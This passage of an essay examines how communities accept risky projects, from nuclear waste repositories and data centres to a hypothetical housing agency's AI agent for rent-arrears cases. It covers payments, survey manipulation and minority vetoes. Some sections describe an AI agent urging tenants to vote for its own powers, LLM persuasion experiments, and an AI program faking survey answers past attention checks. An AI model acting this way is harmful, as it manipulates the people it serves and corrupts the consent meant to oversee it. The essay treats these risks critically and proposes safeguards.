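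Within Nevada, opposition to Yucca Mountain also grew with distance from the site, according to research that O'Hare cites. One likely reason is that people feared their whole state would become known as the nation's dump. A survey of the nearest towns would have missed those people, much as the NWMO's focus on the nearest communities missed objections from farther away.

In Sweden, test drilling for nuclear waste sites provoked local protests in the 1980s. In the early 1990s SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear industry, began inviting municipalities to volunteer for preliminary studies instead. Voters said no in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left both municipalities. It then studied others and in 2009 chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, as the repository site. The local council accepted the repository in 2020, the national government approved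 it in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

The two early refusals are the most persuasive part of the Swedish case because they gave later communities better evidence than a promise that SKB would leave if asked. Swedish law did allow the government to override a municipality's veto in exceptional circumstances, but the government never had to decide whether to use that power in this case.

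The experience of three countries can't prove that asking first works better. Forsmark already had a nuclear power station, so many residents knew the industry and some worked in it. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and a very influential senator from the state opposed the site. Canada has a site but no licence, and doesn't expect to begin construction until about 2033.

Survey research supports the narrower claim that people care about how sites are chosen. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) examined why people oppose nuclear waste repositories near their home towns. The economic effects people expected and the risks they saw both mattered a great deal in predicting whether they would accept a repository. Adding their opinions of the rules for choosing the site improved the predictions. People who found the rules acceptable were more willing to host a repository,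 and the rules they found acceptable were essentially the ones they considered fair.

As with trust and mining, the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who want the jobs may see any procedure that brings them as fair. Risk and economic effects also influenced acceptance more than fairness did. For the housing agency, this suggests that a fair vote might win over some tenants with mild doubts about the agent, but probably few who expect to lose their homes because of it.

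### The 41 votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives these figures and reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a *Mother Jones* report that put the total at "nearly 40".

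The two counts probably use different definitions of a single measure. For example, four townships in Madison County, Illinois, voted on whether they supported data-centre development, and counting their votes as one measure would reduce 41 to 38. Both accounts give the same number of states and the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Most of the measures proposed restrictions, so a voter who opposed data centres usually had to vote yes. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes voters who "backed restrictions". Even Harwood's voters only rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres, and did not approve a data centre.

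The measures also differed in legal force:

| Place | What voters decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewater, Florida | To put a ban on data centres in the city charter | Binding |
| Joliet, Illinois | Nearly 80% said the council should not approve AI data centres | Advisory |
| Four townships in Madison County, Illinois | Between 74% and 83% voted against data centres | Advisory |
| Bloomington, Illinois | 77.5% wanted a moratorium on very large data centres | Advisory |

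At least six Illinois votes were therefore advisory, so Mother Jones overstated the results when it reported that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centres or halted planned ones. Joliet's council can still approve one, though its members now know what most voters think. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre, but a recall does not by itself cancel a project.

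The 41 places were also not a random sample of American communities, so we can't infer from 40 out of 41 that about 98% of communities would refuse a data centre. A measure reaches the ballot because residents petition for it or officials put it there, and they have little reason to do so where nobody minds. In Bloomington, more than 100 residents came to a township meeting and voted to add the question. A town that quietly welcomed a data centre would not appear in the count.

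However, selection explains only part of the opposition in the Illinois votes. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, which is close to the Illinois levels even though the poll covered voters everywhere. But respondents were judging an unspecified data centre, with no information on the site, the electricity bills or what the developer would offer in return, so some of the 76% might accept a particular proposal.

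In Canada, by contrast, communities volunteered to learn about the repository and could leave the process, so those that voted in 2024 were unusually likely to say yes. Their votes show that a patient developer can find willing hosts for something most places would refuse. The American votes show how people responded when the industry had expanded quickly and a ballot measure was one of the few ways to slow it.

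The two kinds of vote also have different defaults. If nobody in an American town organises a ballot measure, a data centre with permits can go ahead, whereas under an acceptance gate it can't proceed until enough people have said yes. The developer therefore has to do the organising, which matters most for people with little time or money to do it themselves.

### What carries over to AI agents

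The most useful practice to borrow is to ask for commitment in stages. The hypothetical housing agency could first run its AI agent on closed cases, which affects no current tenant. It could then ask the 1,000 tenants in arrears to let the agent draft notices for officers to check. It would wait a few months before asking them to let the agent start proceedings alone. By then, tenants would have some experience of how the agent behaves, and agreeing to drafts would not have committed them to anything more.

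Asking for consent in stages is only worthwhile if people can still refuse at the later stages. The possible change in Canada's federal process shows the risk, because agreeing to a study of a project can become the first step of a project that is going ahead anyway. The agency's board should list all the stages at the start, say which ones need a new vote, and give up its power to drop a vote later.

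A right to refuse also has to be believable. SKB could leave Malå because it had other places to look, and the NWMO kept two areas under consideration until the end. The agency has no alternative group of tenants, but it can keep its current officers working on arrears while the vote is open. If it cuts their jobs before the vote, tenants will rightly suspect that the decision has already been made.

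The time that communities had to decide is harder to copy. Wabigoon Lake spent more than 12 years on its decision, and an AI agent might go through dozens of versions in that time. Tenants don't need to learn geology, so a couple of months might be enough for meetings, independent advice and reviewing the test results, but a software update could still arrive between the first meeting and the vote. The agency would do better to ask tenants to accept a set of limits than a particular version. The limits could state what the agent may do, when an officer must check its work and how many mistakes it may make. An update within those limits would need new tests but no new vote, and one that exceeded them would go back to the tenants.

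A search for volunteers would not help the agency much. A country needs only one or two nuclear waste repositories, so one willing community can solve the problem for everyone else. But an AI agent used across the whole agency would affect every tenant in arrears, and one estate cannot consent for another. A willing estate would be a good place for a trial, though the results would probably look better there than elsewhere.

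Because the agent has no fixed site, the people it affects also have no existing body to speak for them. Ignace had a council that could hire consultants, negotiate terms and sign an agreement before it declared the township willing. Dyment and Borups Corners had no council and did not become hosts, and the tenants in arrears are more like them than like Ignace. The tenants don't know who the others are, because the agency can't publish a list of people in debt. Olson's small group with a lot to lose can beat a larger one only if its members can find each other. The agency could pay for an adviser, chosen by the tenants' association or a legal charity, to contact the tenants confidentially and negotiate for them before they vote.

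An agent, however, is much easier to withdraw than a repository. The Canadian repository project would run for about 175 years, from preparing the site to monitoring it after closure, and digging up the waste would be a huge undertaking. The agency would need only an afternoon to remove the agent's permission to start proceedings. It is therefore reasonable to allow a small trial on weaker evidence than anyone should accept for a repository. But removing the permission stops only new cases. Tenants would still face the proceedings already under way, so the plan they vote on should also promise that an officer will review every open case if the agency withdraws the agent.

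## Can acceptance be bought or manipulated?

Money can persuade some people, but in several studies an offer of payment left support unchanged or lowered it. An organisation can more easily manipulate the measurement of acceptance by repeating a survey until the result is favourable, having a chatbot argue its case, or leaving everyone who said "don't do it" out of its report.

### Payment in Wolfenschiessen

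In the early 1990s Nagra, a company set up by Switzerland's producers of nuclear waste, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste under Mount Wellenberg, beside the village of Wolfenschiessen. *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) reports on 305 interviews with residents. When interviewers did not mention money, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. When they asked again and offered payment, support fell to 24.6%, and larger sums did not raise it. Sampling error in a survey of this size is about six points either way, too small to explain a 26-point fall.

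The three economists give two explanations. One is the bribe effect, in which people who see the repository as a moral question regard the money as a bribe and refuse it. The other is crowding out. Some residents were willing to host the waste because it had to go somewhere and they felt a duty to help. Once someone offered to pay them, they judged the repository as a business deal and thought it was a poor one.

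The offer became formal about a year later, in May 1994, when Nagra, the village and the canton of Nidwalden signed an agreement worth 3.5 million Swiss francs a year to the village for forty years, according to *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs* (Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024). The canton's electricity company would also get free power worth about the same amount. In June a town meeting voted in favour by roughly three to two. The developer's account, *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, puts the yes vote at 63%.

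Frey and his colleagues explain the reversal with what they call a compensation cycle. Their paper's title refers to a play by Friedrich Dürrenmatt in which a rich old woman offers an impoverished town a fortune to kill a man. The townspeople refuse in outrage, then gradually come to accept the offer. Similarly, an offer of money to host a repository may at first provoke moral rejection, but support can recover as the community debates the offer and gets used to it.

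The evidence for the cycle is weak because the survey and the meeting measured different things. Residents at the meeting may have differed from those interviewed, and they were voting on a signed agreement after a year of local argument. The vote shows that the village could accept an offer that included money, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind.

Opponents had secured a right of veto for the whole canton, so the village's approval was not enough. The canton's voters refused the necessary concession on 25 June 1995, with 52.5% against. Wolfenschiessen itself voted 55.3% in favour, on a turnout of nearly 90%. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a case study of the dispute, reports that opposition exceeded 60% in the neighbouring municipalities of Dallenwil and Oberdorf. Dallenwil expected noise and traffic from the construction, but Nagra had offered it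 no money.

The developer then revised the plan to start with an exploratory tunnel, make the waste retrievable, and extend the payments to every municipality in the canton and to Engelberg, a resort just across the cantonal border. In September 2002 the canton's voters refused again, this time with 57.5% against. Wolfenschiessen again voted in favour. Dallenwil, which now stood to receive money, voted 62.9% against.

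A survey in January 2007 asked 532 residents of the canton how they had voted. Only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had switched to yes in 2002, while 3% of yes-voters said they had switched to no. These figures rely on people's memories of votes up to twelve years earlier, and fewer than a third of the households approached replied. Still, they give no sign that the wider payments persuaded many opponents. The case study suggests this may be partly because many residents saw the second vote as an affront, since it reopened a question they had already answered.

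Splitting the decision into steps may have added to that resentment. A study of the 1995 result had concluded that opposition would have been weaker if voters had not had to decide on the exploration and the repository together, so the developer proposed separate votes, starting with the tunnel. But it proposed this only after losing, and opponents saw it as a way around the result.

According to Berclaz and colleagues, the understanding in 1998 was that a second refusal would rule Wellenberg out. Yet by 2011 it was one of six candidate regions for the same kind of waste, and nearly 80% of the canton's voters opposed it in an advisory vote but could no longer block it. World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant* explains that Switzerland had changed its nuclear law after the earlier refusals and removed the cantons' veto, though a national referendum could still stop a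 repository. Nagra's president, Hans Issler, had told Swissinfo after the 2002 vote that he wanted parliament to take the veto away (*Swiss fail to find a place for nuclear waste*).

### Why payment works in some studies and not in others

*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling et al., 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about Yucca Mountain. As in Wolfenschiessen, offering an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. People's willingness to accept the site depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it.

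Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) ran a much larger experiment in Germany, reported in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* They asked about 6,600 household heads to vote in an imaginary referendum on a new overhead power line in their neighbourhood, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group was told nothing about money. The second was told that the community would receive €100, €250 or €500 per household each year, which by law it would have to spend on conserving nature and the landscape. The third was told that their own household would receive one of those sums each year.

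| Yearly offer per household | Yes votes if the community gets the money | Yes votes if the household gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| All three sums together | 65.5% | 62.6% |

Community payments had no statistically significant effect on support. Personal payments of €100 and €250 lowered support by about five points, while the drop at €500 was small enough to be due to chance.

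The researchers used a model of crowding out developed by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. A resident chooses how much support, *s*, to give the project so as to maximise:

> *u*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × (*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* is its benefit to her, *e* is the harm it does her and *r* is the payment. The term *m* is the satisfaction she gets from helping to solve a national problem, and *c* is the cost of the effort. A larger payment changes her support in two ways. It makes a successful project worth more to her, which encourages her to support it. But it may also reduce the satisfaction she gets from each extra bit of support, because she no longer feels that she is acting from public spirit. Under the model's assumptions, support rises with payment only if:

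> *p*<sub>*s*</sub> + *m*<sub>*sr*</sub> > 0

The first term is how much a little more support raises the project's chances, and it is always positive. The second is how much a little more money changes the satisfaction people get from giving support. If the terms were 0.02 and −0.03, the total would be −0.01, and a bigger payment would reduce support.

The model can explain why support fell among people offered personal payments, but it fits the results for community payments less well. Simora and his co-authors had expected community payments to raise support, because money for the landscape should not make anybody feel bought, but support did not rise.

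The reasons people gave suggest another explanation. An offer of €250 a year to live near a power line may lead residents to suspect harm that had not worried them before. Of those who had been offered money in either form and voted no, about 37% said they took the offer as a sign of harmful effects. Only 10% said it was too low, and more than half said they did not want to spoil the landscape.

The evidence that payment lowers acceptance is weaker than the evidence that it fails to raise acceptance. When the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to get a new power line nearby, no payment had a significant effect. The published version of the paper, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2020), says only that personal incentives "may have a negative effect".

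*Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about money. In a randomised choice experiment, the prospect of a nearby waste repository made people less willing to accept nuclear power. The paper attributes this partly to free-riding by people who want the electricity but not the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free-riding. An earlier version of the paper describes the incentives as part of a package with a local referendum.

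Having a vote can't fully explain when money works, because the German experiment also included a referendum. The studies also measured different things. Bonev and colleagues examined whether people accepted nuclear power when a repository came with it, while participants in the German experiment voted on a particular line.

People's motives before the offer may matter more. A payment addresses the complaint of someone who objects because she bears the costs while others get the benefits, but it adds little for someone who already accepts the project out of duty, and it can weaken that sense of duty. Half of the people interviewed in Wolfenschiessen and two-thirds of the German control group were willing before anyone mentioned money, so both places had a lot of support to lose. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it directly.

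How a payment is arranged may also matter. *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues, 1995), an earlier report on the Swiss survey, found that people disliked siting procedures with elements of an auction but approved of giving authority to the affected community. Asking residents to name their own price is also unreliable. *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept* (Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues, 2025) found that, for wind farm compensation, open-ended questions about the amount gave different results from a single yes-or-no offer.

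Suppose the invented housing agency offers to write off a month's rent for each of the 1,000 tenants in arrears if they accept the AI agent. Few are likely to feel a civic duty to help their landlord automate debt collection, so there is little public spirit for payment to crowd out. They also need the money badly. Payment might therefore work much better on them than on Swiss villagers, but a tenant might then accept only because they were desperate for a month's rent.

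Banning all payments would also be unfair, because the agency would keep all the savings from a system whose risks fall on the tenants. The agency could instead ask each tenant whether they would accept the plan without the rent credit, and apply the threshold to those answers. If enough tenants accept, the agency can share the savings afterwards. It should also promise a fixed sum to any tenant who receives a notice because of the agent's error, regardless of how anyone voted.

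### What official records leave out

An organisation can also distort acceptance when it summarises people's views for decision-makers. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents about public-sector technology in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that official records keep the comments that fit an agency's categories and leave out demands not to use a system at all. They call this the legibility trap, borrowing from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society to make it easier to administer.

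Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm since August 2016 to score families when someone reports maltreatment to its child-welfare hotline. According to the county's FAQ, it sought community input through various meetings, including six about the project. But an evaluation shows that the "stakeholders" were mainly caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the tool among the participants.

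People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already held. In separate research, affected families had raised a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that addressed this objection, even to reject it. An ethical review was about whether the county should use the most accurate tool available, which left no room for families who thought the county should not score them this way at all.

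Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents campaigned against it for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councilman explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool for justice.

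Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a demand not to use the technology as one preference to weigh against others. This is a weaker example of filtering than Allegheny, because the council heard the demand and voted against it. They also rely on a radio station's report of the meeting rather than the council's minutes. Their point about the ordinance Detroit adopted afterwards, in 2021, is stronger. It required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves could define.

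Oakland partly avoided this problem. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that set Oakland apart. The law created a power to refuse before any particular consultation began. The commission is independent of the police. The city department that wants the technology must make the case for it and report on its use every year.

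Even this arrangement depended on the police to supply information. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the matter.

All this evidence comes from documents, so it can show what an agency wrote down but not everything its officials heard or what changed their minds. A manager in Allegheny might have altered the tool after a conversation that nobody recorded. Deciding what a document omits also takes more judgement than describing what it contains, and Pandey and Saxena settled their disagreements by discussion without reporting how often they had agreed. They chose the three cases to illustrate different parts of their argument, so the cases can't show how common the problem is.

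The housing agency could easily repeat Allegheny's mistake. Suppose 60 tenants add comments to their survey forms. Of these, 35 write that an AI agent should never start proceedings against anyone, and 25 ask for fewer errors. If the summary has headings only for accuracy, privacy and ease of use, the board will learn that 25 tenants want fewer errors but not that 35 object to an agent starting proceedings at all. The survey firm needs a heading for outright refusal before it starts reading the forms.

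### Chatbots that persuade

Mining companies had to send staff or leaflets to make their case, but the housing agency's AI agent already talks to tenants every day. If a tenant asks the agent how to vote on its powers, it can urge her to vote yes.

Experiments suggest that such a campaign could work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated how far they agreed with statements about British politics before and after a language model tried to persuade some of them to adopt an assigned position. The study measured the effect as the difference in final opinion between those people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

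Conversations with an AI model shifted opinion more than a written message from the same model. The difference was 2.94 percentage points (41% more) for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52% more) for GPT-4.5, which implies that a conversation shifted opinion by about 10 points in total. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A shift of 10 points in average agreement does not mean that 10% of people changed from no to yes. If most tenants felt strongly, a chatbot might move their ratings without changing many votes, but a smaller shift could change the result if many were undecided. It also matters whether persuasion changes what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, using petitions among other things, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

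Campaigners could also use people to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment comparing chatbots with a human advocate on one issue, college tuition for illegal immigrants. Participants talked to a chatbot, watched the advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. This design can't separate the chatbot's skill from the advantage of a longer, interactive format. For the agency, though, the practical comparison is between a leaflet and a chatbot, which differ in both ways.

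None of these experiments involved a landlord and its debtors. Tenants who distrust the agency may ignore what its agent tells them, and people in arrears have more at stake than paid participants discussing the minimum wage. The experiments also used older models than those available by late 2026.

Changing someone's mind is not always manipulation. A tenant might accept the plan after learning that only a court can evict her, and a deliberative forum exists partly so that people can reconsider. But in this case the agency would write the chatbot's instructions, and the tenants would have no equivalent. The chatbot should therefore refuse to argue about the vote. It could instead give tenants a short text approved by both the agency and the tenants' association, along with the phone number of an independent adviser. In a small trial, the outside survey firm could test whether the chat window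 itself affects tenants' answers by randomly assigning them to receive the text on paper or in the chat, then comparing their answers.

### False respondents

AI can also answer surveys in place of people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI program that took online surveys as an invented person. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that the program passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 American election, adding 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

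The housing survey would be just as vulnerable if it used an open web link. Suppose 400 tenants reply and 220 of them, or 55%, say yes. Adding 50 false yes answers would raise the result to 270 out of 450, exactly the 60% threshold. If 248 of 400 tenants had said yes, opponents could bring acceptance down from 62% to just under 60% by adding 14 false refusals.

Unlike a national pollster, the agency knows exactly who the 1,000 tenants are, so the survey firm can post each of them a single-use code. This makes it much harder to invent respondents, but it doesn't prove who used the code. A relative might answer for a tenant, a housing officer might influence her answers while helping with the form, or her AI assistant might fill it in. The answer is still hers if she told the assistant what she thinks, but not if it guessed from her emails. The firm could phone a random sample of those who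 replied and check that their recorded answers are correct.

### Asking until the answer is yes

An organisation can get a misleading result from genuine answers by running several surveys and reporting the best one. Suppose a company's agent affects hundreds of thousands of people, 55% of whom accept it, and the company needs a survey showing at least 60% acceptance to expand deployment. A single random sample of 400 people has only about a one in 40 chance of reaching that threshold.

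If the company takes ten fresh samples, the chance that all ten stay below 60% is 0.975 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.78. The chance that at least one passes is:

> 1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.22

The company therefore has a better than one in five chance of being able to announce that 60% of people accept its agent, even though nobody has changed their mind. If it runs a survey every month for two years, the chance rises to about 45%.

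The danger is smaller for the housing agency, because a sample of 400 covers a large share of its 1,000 tenants in arrears. The chance of passing by luck is about 0.6% with one sample and 6% with ten. But drawing ten samples would annoy tenants, who would each receive the same question four times on average.

Publishing all ten results largely removes the problem. Readers could see that acceptance averaged about 55% across 4,000 answers, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and would give little weight to the one survey that reached 60%.

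Changing the question between surveys is harder to detect, because each version can look reasonable. Governments also change questions. When Bulgaria's opposition demanded a referendum on the cancelled Belene nuclear plant, the government amended the question to ask about building "a new nuclear power plant" without mentioning Belene, according to The Moscow Times' *Bulgarians to vote on Russian nuclear plant project*. A voter might want nuclear power but not at Belene, or the reverse.

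An organisation can have good reasons to ask again after a refusal. The housing agency might revise its plan so that an officer checks every notice, and tenants might prefer that. Before asking again, the agency should have to explain what has changed and wait for a period set in advance, perhaps six months. The Wellenberg votes suggest that even a substantially revised plan can fail if people believe the organisation did not respect their first answer.

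### Safeguards

The agency would need to adopt its safeguards before it knows how tenants are likely to vote.

| Risk | Safeguard | How the housing agency could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency picks a friendly pollster or a favourable method | Independent commissioning | The agency pays, but a tenants' body or regulator hires the survey firm and can dismiss it |
| The agency changes the question or waits for a good moment | Question and date fixed in advance | The firm publishes the wording, threshold, closing date and counting rules a month before the survey |
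| Someone invents or alters answers | Verified respondents | Each tenant gets a single-use code, and the firm checks a random sample by phone |
| The agency repeats the survey or hides objections | Publication of every result | The firm registers each survey before it starts and publishes all totals, with comments stripped of personal details |
| Tenants say yes because they need the money | Benefits that don't depend on a yes | The agency funds debt advice whichever way tenants vote |
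| The AI agent campaigns for itself | Neutral information | The agent gives only the agreed text and refers tenants to an adviser |

It matters that a survey is commissioned independently, even when the firm running it is competent and honest. In *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, Nagra reports that 66% of respondents across Switzerland would accept a deep repository. Nagra, which wants to build the repository, commissioned the survey from the research institute gfs.bern. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but Nagra had an interest in what the survey asked and in how the public heard about the results.

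Oakland's commission shows that an independent body can do little without money and information. The body that commissions the tenants' survey needs paid staff and a right to see the agent's test results and the agency's earlier surveys. The agency should have to hand these over before the vote, because a court case afterwards would come too late for tenants who had already answered.

The codes that show an answer is genuine also link it to a name, so verification conflicts with privacy. The survey firm should not let the agency see the list matching codes to names, and should destroy the list once any challenges are over. It should also withhold results for very small groups. If only three tenants in one building are in arrears and all three refuse, a building-by-building table would reveal how each of them voted.

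A fixed date can also cause trouble if testers find a serious fault in the agent a week before the survey closes, because tenants who have already replied will have judged a different system from the one they would get. The independent body should then be able to stop the survey, publish the fault and survey everyone again. The agency should not have that power, because it could cancel a survey that was going badly.

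## What should happen when a minority objects?

An AI agent's use should not expand if the people it could seriously harm refuse, even when overall acceptance is high. Those people need their own acceptance threshold, and some objections, such as a credible claim of discrimination, should not depend on a vote.

Suppose the housing agency asks all 10,000 tenants whether its AI agent may start arrears proceedings. Of the 9,000 who are up to date with their rent, 85% accept, but only 20% of the 1,000 in arrears do. In total, 7,850 tenants (78.5%) accept, well above a 60% threshold, even though 80% of those in arrears, the tenants the agent could immediately act against, have refused.

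The agency could avoid this result by asking only the tenants in arrears, who face the most serious harm, but the same problem can occur within that group. Perhaps 50 of the 1,000 tenants in arrears are late every month only because their benefits arrive a week after the rent is due. The agent would open a case against each of them every month, and the other 950 could outvote them.

### Six decision rules

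The result depends heavily on the rule the agency chooses:

| Rule | Result on these figures |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of all tenants | Passes with 78.5% |
| Two-thirds supermajority of all tenants | Passes with 78.5% |
| 60% in each group | Fails, because only 20% of tenants in arrears accept |
| 60% overall, weighted by exposure | Passes with 61.8% if each tenant in arrears counts five times; fails with 50.8% if each counts ten times |
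| Individual opt-out | The agent may start cases against the 200 tenants in arrears who accept, and officers handle the other 800 |
| Unanimity | Fails, with 2,150 refusals |

A simple majority vote takes little effort and treats every tenant equally, but it doesn't account for how much each person stands to lose. Requiring a supermajority gives the exposed group little extra protection, since a plan could reach 90% acceptance with no support from tenants in arrears. An 80% threshold would block the plan here, but the plan would pass if acceptance among the other tenants rose from 85% to 87%.

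A separate threshold prevents the larger group's acceptance from outweighing the smaller group's objections, but it also lets 401 tenants in arrears block something that everyone else wants. They could use that power to ask for an officer to check each notice, which is reasonable, or to demand a rent write-off that has little to do with the agent.

Each additional group also makes a pass less likely. If the agency divided the 1,000 tenants into 20 groups of 50, and each tenant independently had a 65% chance of accepting, each group would have about an 81% chance of reaching 60% acceptance. The chance that all 20 would reach it would be less than 2%.

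Weighting avoids giving any group a veto, but someone has to choose the weight. If each tenant in arrears counts *w* times, acceptance is:

> (7,650 + 200*w*) ÷ (9,000 + 1,000*w*)

This falls below 60% once *w* exceeds about 5.6. Nobody can measure exposure precisely enough to tell whether the right weight is five or six, so whoever sets the weight decides the outcome.

Requiring unanimity protects everyone who objects, but unanimity is almost impossible to achieve. Even if each of 10,000 tenants were 99.9% likely to accept, the chance that all of them would accept is about 1 in 22,000. A tenant with no objection to the agent could also hold out until the agency paid her.

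Econlib's *The Calculus of Consent*, an online edition of a book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyses this trade-off. A person expects two kinds of cost from a group decision. External costs come from other people's actions, over which she has no direct control, and decision-making costs come from taking part. If *k* is the share of the group that must agree, the best rule has the lowest total:

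> total cost(*k*) = external cost(*k*) + decision-making cost(*k*)

As *k* rises, fewer decisions go against her, but bargaining takes longer. In an invented example, moving from a simple majority to three-quarters might cut her external cost from £40 to £20 and raise her decision-making cost from £5 to £15, lowering the total from £45 to £35. Unanimity might remove the external cost but require £200 of bargaining. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered.

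The calculation works best for people who don't know whether future decisions will help or hurt them. A tenant who pays on time today may lose her job next year, so she has some reason to want protection for tenants in arrears. But an average doesn't show how the cost is distributed. An average external cost of £20 per tenant could mean £200 for each tenant in arrears and nothing for anyone else.

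The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. In the housing case, for example, if one refusal keeps officers in charge of arrears, the 7,850 tenants who accepted the agent must live with an arrangement they may not have agreed to.

For arrears proceedings, a separate threshold is the best of these rules if the agency creates few groups and bases them on serious harm.

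### Who draws the groups?

An agency can change the result by redefining the group. Suppose it counts as exposed any tenant who has been in arrears in the past five years. This adds 3,000 people who now pay on time, 85% of whom accept. In the enlarged group, 2,750 of 4,000 people accept, or 69%, and the plan passes even though the tenants now in arrears still refuse.

Ho (2023), in *Social License and Nonmarket Strategies Based on Social Contract Theory*, argues that replacing community consent with a majority vote is a problem where power is unequal, citing Chevron's experience in Nigeria's Niger Delta. In Ho's account, Chevron negotiated separate agreements with different ethnic groups. The dominant Itsekiri secured a favourable deal, and the Ijaw compared it with their own and asked for more. The Itsekiri objected that the Ijaw were already getting too much. Chevron failed to keep unrealistic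 promises, and violence between the groups in 2003 forced it to shut down local operations.

But this is a poor example of majority rule. Ho does not describe a vote, and Human Rights Watch's *The Warri Crisis* (2003) reports that the Itsekiri dominated local government although they were the smallest of the three groups in the conflict. They were the main victims of the violence that year. Human Rights Watch called the conflict "essentially a fight over money", driven by competition for political office and stolen oil after fraudulent elections.

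The timing also weakens Ho's argument. Chevron introduced its best-known community agreements after the violence, according to PIND Foundation's *Lessons Learned from Chevron’s GMOU Process*, and CBI's *Engaging Stakeholders in the Niger Delta* (2009) dates them to 2005. These agreements can't have caused the 2003 crisis, though earlier deals may have added to the rivalry.

The case is more useful as evidence about disputes over boundaries. Human Rights Watch reports that the first major outbreak of violence, in 1997, followed the creation of a new local government area with its headquarters in an Itsekiri area, although the Ijaw had expected it to be in an Ijaw town. Fighting in early 2003 centred on the number and boundaries of electoral wards. Giving each ethnic group its own vote might only have shifted the dispute to who belonged to which group.

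The 2003 conflict damaged half a billion dollars' worth of Chevron's holdings, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Chevron Considers Gmou Model Successful*. The company then signed agreements with eight clusters of communities, each of which formed a council to manage development projects. CBI, which helped with the later renegotiations, reports that many of those involved felt the original talks had not credibly included community views. Disputes over shares continued. In 2011, Ijaw communities rejected a formula that they alleged would give the Itsekiri 65% and the Ijaw 25% in one phase of a gas project (Amaize and Omafuaire, 2011).

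A housing agency is unlikely to provoke anything like this, but it shouldn't define the groups for its own vote. The independent body that commissions the survey could do that and hear appeals.

### Whose complaint is strongest?

A separate threshold is based on the idea that serious harm to a few people can matter more than small benefits to many. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a version of this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, a form of contractualism, people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's reasons for rejecting a principle count separately, so small benefits to many people don't add up to one large reason.

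In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident traps a worker in a television station's transmitter room and leaves him in severe pain. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should free him immediately, however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint about missing part of a match is nearly as serious as his.

Suppose the housing agent saves each tenant £30 a year, or £300,000 in total, while its mistakes cost 12 tenants £5,000 each, or £60,000 in total. Tenants as a group gain £240,000, which favours the agent. A contractualist would instead compare one tenant's £5,000 loss with another's £30 gain, and would object to the agent unless every alternative left somebody with an equally serious complaint.

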